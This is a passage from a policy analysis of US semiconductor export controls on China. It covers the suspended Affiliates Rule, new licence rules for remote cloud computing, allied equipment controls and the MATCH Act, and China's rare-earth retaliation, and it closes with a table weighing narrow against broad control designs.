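WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on who owns Chinese firms, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would add to the roughly 1,300 already listed. The number of active buyers is probably much smaller, because the count includes closed firms and WireScreen benefits when exporters worry about ownership. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), BIS expected that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Perhaps few of the 20,000 buy anything under American jurisdiction, or BIS expected sellers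 to drop such customers instead of applying. The second explanation fits what American suppliers did after ordinary listings.

The cost of checking can have the same result. If a seller would have to spend $3,000 to trace the owners of a customer that brings in $2,000 of profit, it does better to drop the customer, even if no listed firm owns any of it.

A target can still get around the ownership rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent or selling to a friendly buyer. The sale may end the target's control or be a formality, and a foreign supplier will struggle to tell which.

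BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, 41 days after publishing it. The administration had announced the suspension on November 1 as part of a trade deal with China, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Listed firms therefore have 14 months to stock up, reduce their stakes or find other suppliers. A suspended rule with a known return date gives them many of the same incentives to do so as an active rule, but doesn't restrict their purchases in the meantime.

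### Equipment, finished chips or computing time

Equipment controls limit what the target can make for itself, but they act slowly because factories can keep using the machines they have. The clearest success is the Dutch ban on selling EUV lithography machines to China, which has kept SMIC's best process well behind TSMC's. Controls on finished chips take effect at once, but the target can still smuggle chips in and, until last month, could also rent them.

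BIS ruled in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that exemption.

- **Data centres.** Sellers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.
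- **Changes of use.** A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. Those that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".
- **Exemption.** The licence requirement leaves out commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or social media app shows its users.
- **Five more countries.** Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale.
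- **Foundries and packagers.** They have to presume that an advanced processor from a designer without BIS approval is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule removes some of the ways to prove otherwise for designers in countries that need a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

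ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. They would have to spread these over more than 1,300 unlinked data centres to keep each one below the threshold. The chips would then be useless for training large models, which requires many chips working together, but they might still be usable for running finished models.

This rule could have removed at most about 17 points of the estimated offset share for 2025, the part that came from rented chips. The real effect will probably be smaller because BIS may grant licences, some renting falls under the exemption, and customers who can't rent may pay more for smuggled chips. The threat of future export restrictions also does little to deter an operator that has all the chips it needs.

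The firms with the least connection to China are in the five new countries. A Malaysian bank that wants its own AI servers now needs a licence, while the Malaysian branch of an American bank does not. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Firms in the five countries can't easily turn to Huawei yet, because Huawei can't meet demand at home, but the rule gives them a reason to switch once it can supply them.

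### Goods made abroad, with or without allies

The foreign direct product rule closed the largest gap in the controls on finished chips when it cut Huawei off from TSMC. It can do much less about a Dutch or Japanese machine with little American technology in it, so the United States needs other governments to restrict those sales.

Japan's controls came nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls came eleven months after them, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile. CEPA added that the Dutch and Japanese controls lacked the American restrictions on end uses and personnel. Even a large coalition's controls leak if sellers outside it can get the goods, as Russia's imports after 2022 showed. A coalition of a few countries might be enough for chipmaking equipment, because only a few countries make the most advanced machines.

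Congress may now try to force a decision. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters).

| Measure | What it would do | Route it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | Licensed sales |
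| Chip Security Act | Require businesses to track their chips | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment | Foreign tools |

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to control remote access, so a later administration could not simply withdraw the November rule. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures in early December. The measures gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

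Under the MATCH Act, the United States could extend its own controls to allies' machines if those allies refuse to match American rules. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a version of the act that could also stop ASML from supplying spare parts and repairs for machines it has already delivered. This would make stockpiling, the usual defence against controls, less effective, because the machines still need maintenance. It would also hurt Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and their customers abroad. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

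The Dutch government rejects the bill's reach into Dutch jurisdiction. ASML argues that cutting China off would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but economic models of coercion predict the same. Congress has since softened the bill, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Reuters, though it would still ban American technology in several advanced tools that China can buy now.

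### How much warning to give

Buyers stock up when they expect a control, as Chinese factories did after Japan announced its equipment controls and before they took effect. A bill in Congress also warns buyers that a control may be coming. Beijing was already denouncing the three chip measures in July 2026 (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). There is little sign of a rush for Dutch machines this time, as China's share of ASML's sales has fallen to about a fifth. Chinese factories may have bought what they needed in earlier years.

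Advance notice weakens a control more when buyers can stock up on the product before the control takes effect. Lithography machines last for many years, so 90 days' notice of a ban on them could weaken it a great deal. Computing time can't be stored, although a customer can bring forward a training run, so the 90 days that BIS gave data centres probably did little to weaken its control.

The firms that most need time to adjust are those a control doesn't target. China's sudden ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants stopped a Honda factory in Mexico within four weeks. A government can restrict the target at once and still give other firms a grace period, as BIS did when it exempted some affiliates of listed firms from the Affiliates Rule until November 28, 2025. The exemption covered affiliates in allied countries and joint ventures with American or allied companies. The law firm Troutman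 (2025) called such cases relatively rare.

### What a wider rule costs

Each extension of a control closes a route that targets have used or could use, but it also affects more firms two or more links from the target. Some of these firms lose suppliers that find compliance checks too expensive, and others decide that American goods are too risky to design into their products. A wider rule also gives the target's government more reason to retaliate, and the retaliation may involve goods unrelated to chips.

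China's controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and electronics, are the best example. China introduced them in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and greatly widened them that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October package also covered some foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), a news site's summary. China had adopted the approach of the American rules on foreign-made goods. A magnet maker in Europe could need a Chinese licence because of the metal it uses, even if it had never bought or sold a controlled chip.

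The October package came within weeks of the Affiliates Rule. The two governments then suspended both in the same deal, and both suspensions now run until January 10, 2027. The timing strongly suggests that each government used its measure to bargain over the other's, but it doesn't show that the Affiliates Rule was the only cause of the October package. Beijing had begun restricting rare earths five months before the rule existed, and as late as 2024 CEPA described Beijing's retaliation as limited, despite the country-wide American controls of 2022.

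China has also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, materials that some chips and military equipment need. 王 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, that the commerce ministry had extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. The ban dates from 2024, so this threat too is older than the Affiliates Rule.

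No study has measured how much the rare earth controls cost firms outside China. Rare earths are a small part of the price of most products that contain them, and new mines and refineries take years to build, so in the short run they are probably essential inputs, and the harm from a shortage can grow at each step of the supply chain. The controls put enough pressure on the United States that it dropped its licence requirement for design software and later suspended a rule that would have covered thousands of firms. A broad rule that a government has to withdraw can leave it worse off than a narrower one it can keep, because the targets will already have started looking for other suppliers.

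### Narrow controls or broad, allied ones

Supporters of narrow controls argue that lost sales weaken American firms and fund research by the rivals who gain those sales. ITIF recommends keeping chip controls to a minimum, and Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants Congress to leave them out of the defence bill. The evidence partly supports this argument. Suppliers of listed firms lost revenue and did not find enough new customers to replace it. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue passed $100 billion in its latest quarter with hardly any sales to China, so the controls have not left it short of money for research. Evidence that the controls strengthen Chinese rivals is mixed. Huawei has taken over much of its home market, but studies disagree about whether listed firms did more research.

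The case for broad, allied controls is that a target will use any route left open. In network models, a broad control does far more damage than a narrow one. TSMC's withdrawal from Huawei also supports broad controls, as does the fact that Chinese buyers replaced half of their lost computing power in 2025. The case is much weaker for ordinary products. Rival makers could replace many of Nexperia's transistors within months, so controlling such parts would do little lasting harm to a target but would hurt carmakers immediately.

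The two camps disagree partly because a control can be broad in different ways. The findings support controlling a short list of products without close substitutes, such as EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and the fastest AI chips, and applying those controls to every major maker and to rented computing time. They give less support to rules like the Affiliates Rule, which for most listed firms restricts nearly everything under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, and leaves sellers to work out who owns their customers. Ownership rules would do less collateral harm if they applied only to the short list.

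A short list has weaknesses too. Officials have to update it as technology changes, and chips just below the limit can do much of the same work. Allied governments may refuse to join, as the Dutch are doing with the MATCH Act. A short list also does not prevent retaliation, because China can restrict rare earths whatever the American rule covers.

In the table, M marks entries that rest mainly on measurement, and I marks entries that rest mainly on inference. The measured effects come from particular firms and periods, so they are a better guide to direction than to size.

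| Design | Expected diversion or replacement | Expected spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a firm | High, through unlisted affiliates and traders (I) | American suppliers lose about 8% of revenue (M) and take on fewer non-listed Chinese customers (M) |
| Adding its half-owned affiliates | Lower, but stakes of 49% escape (I) | High, with thousands more firms to check (I) |
| Country-wide control on finished chips | High while smuggling and renting continue (I) | Small for sellers with other buyers waiting (I) |
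| Country-wide control on equipment, without allies | Other countries' sales rise 66% (M), but only part is replacement (I) | Foreign-owned factories in China probably lose supply (I) |
| Extending controls to foreign-made goods | Low for advanced chips, high for tools with little American content (I) | Huawei's Japanese suppliers lose exports to China, but not total sales (M) |
| Matching equipment controls by allies | Low, if the few makers all join (I) | Allied toolmakers lose sales, and retaliation is more likely (I) |
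| Licences for remote computing | Moderate, through small data centres and exempt uses (I) | Buyers in five more countries face delays (I) |
| Months of warning | High for machines, with Japanese sales up 80% beforehand (M), and low for computing time (I) | Low, because firms have time to adjust (I) |
| Immediate effect | Lower, because buyers can't stock up (I) | High for firms with little stock (I) |
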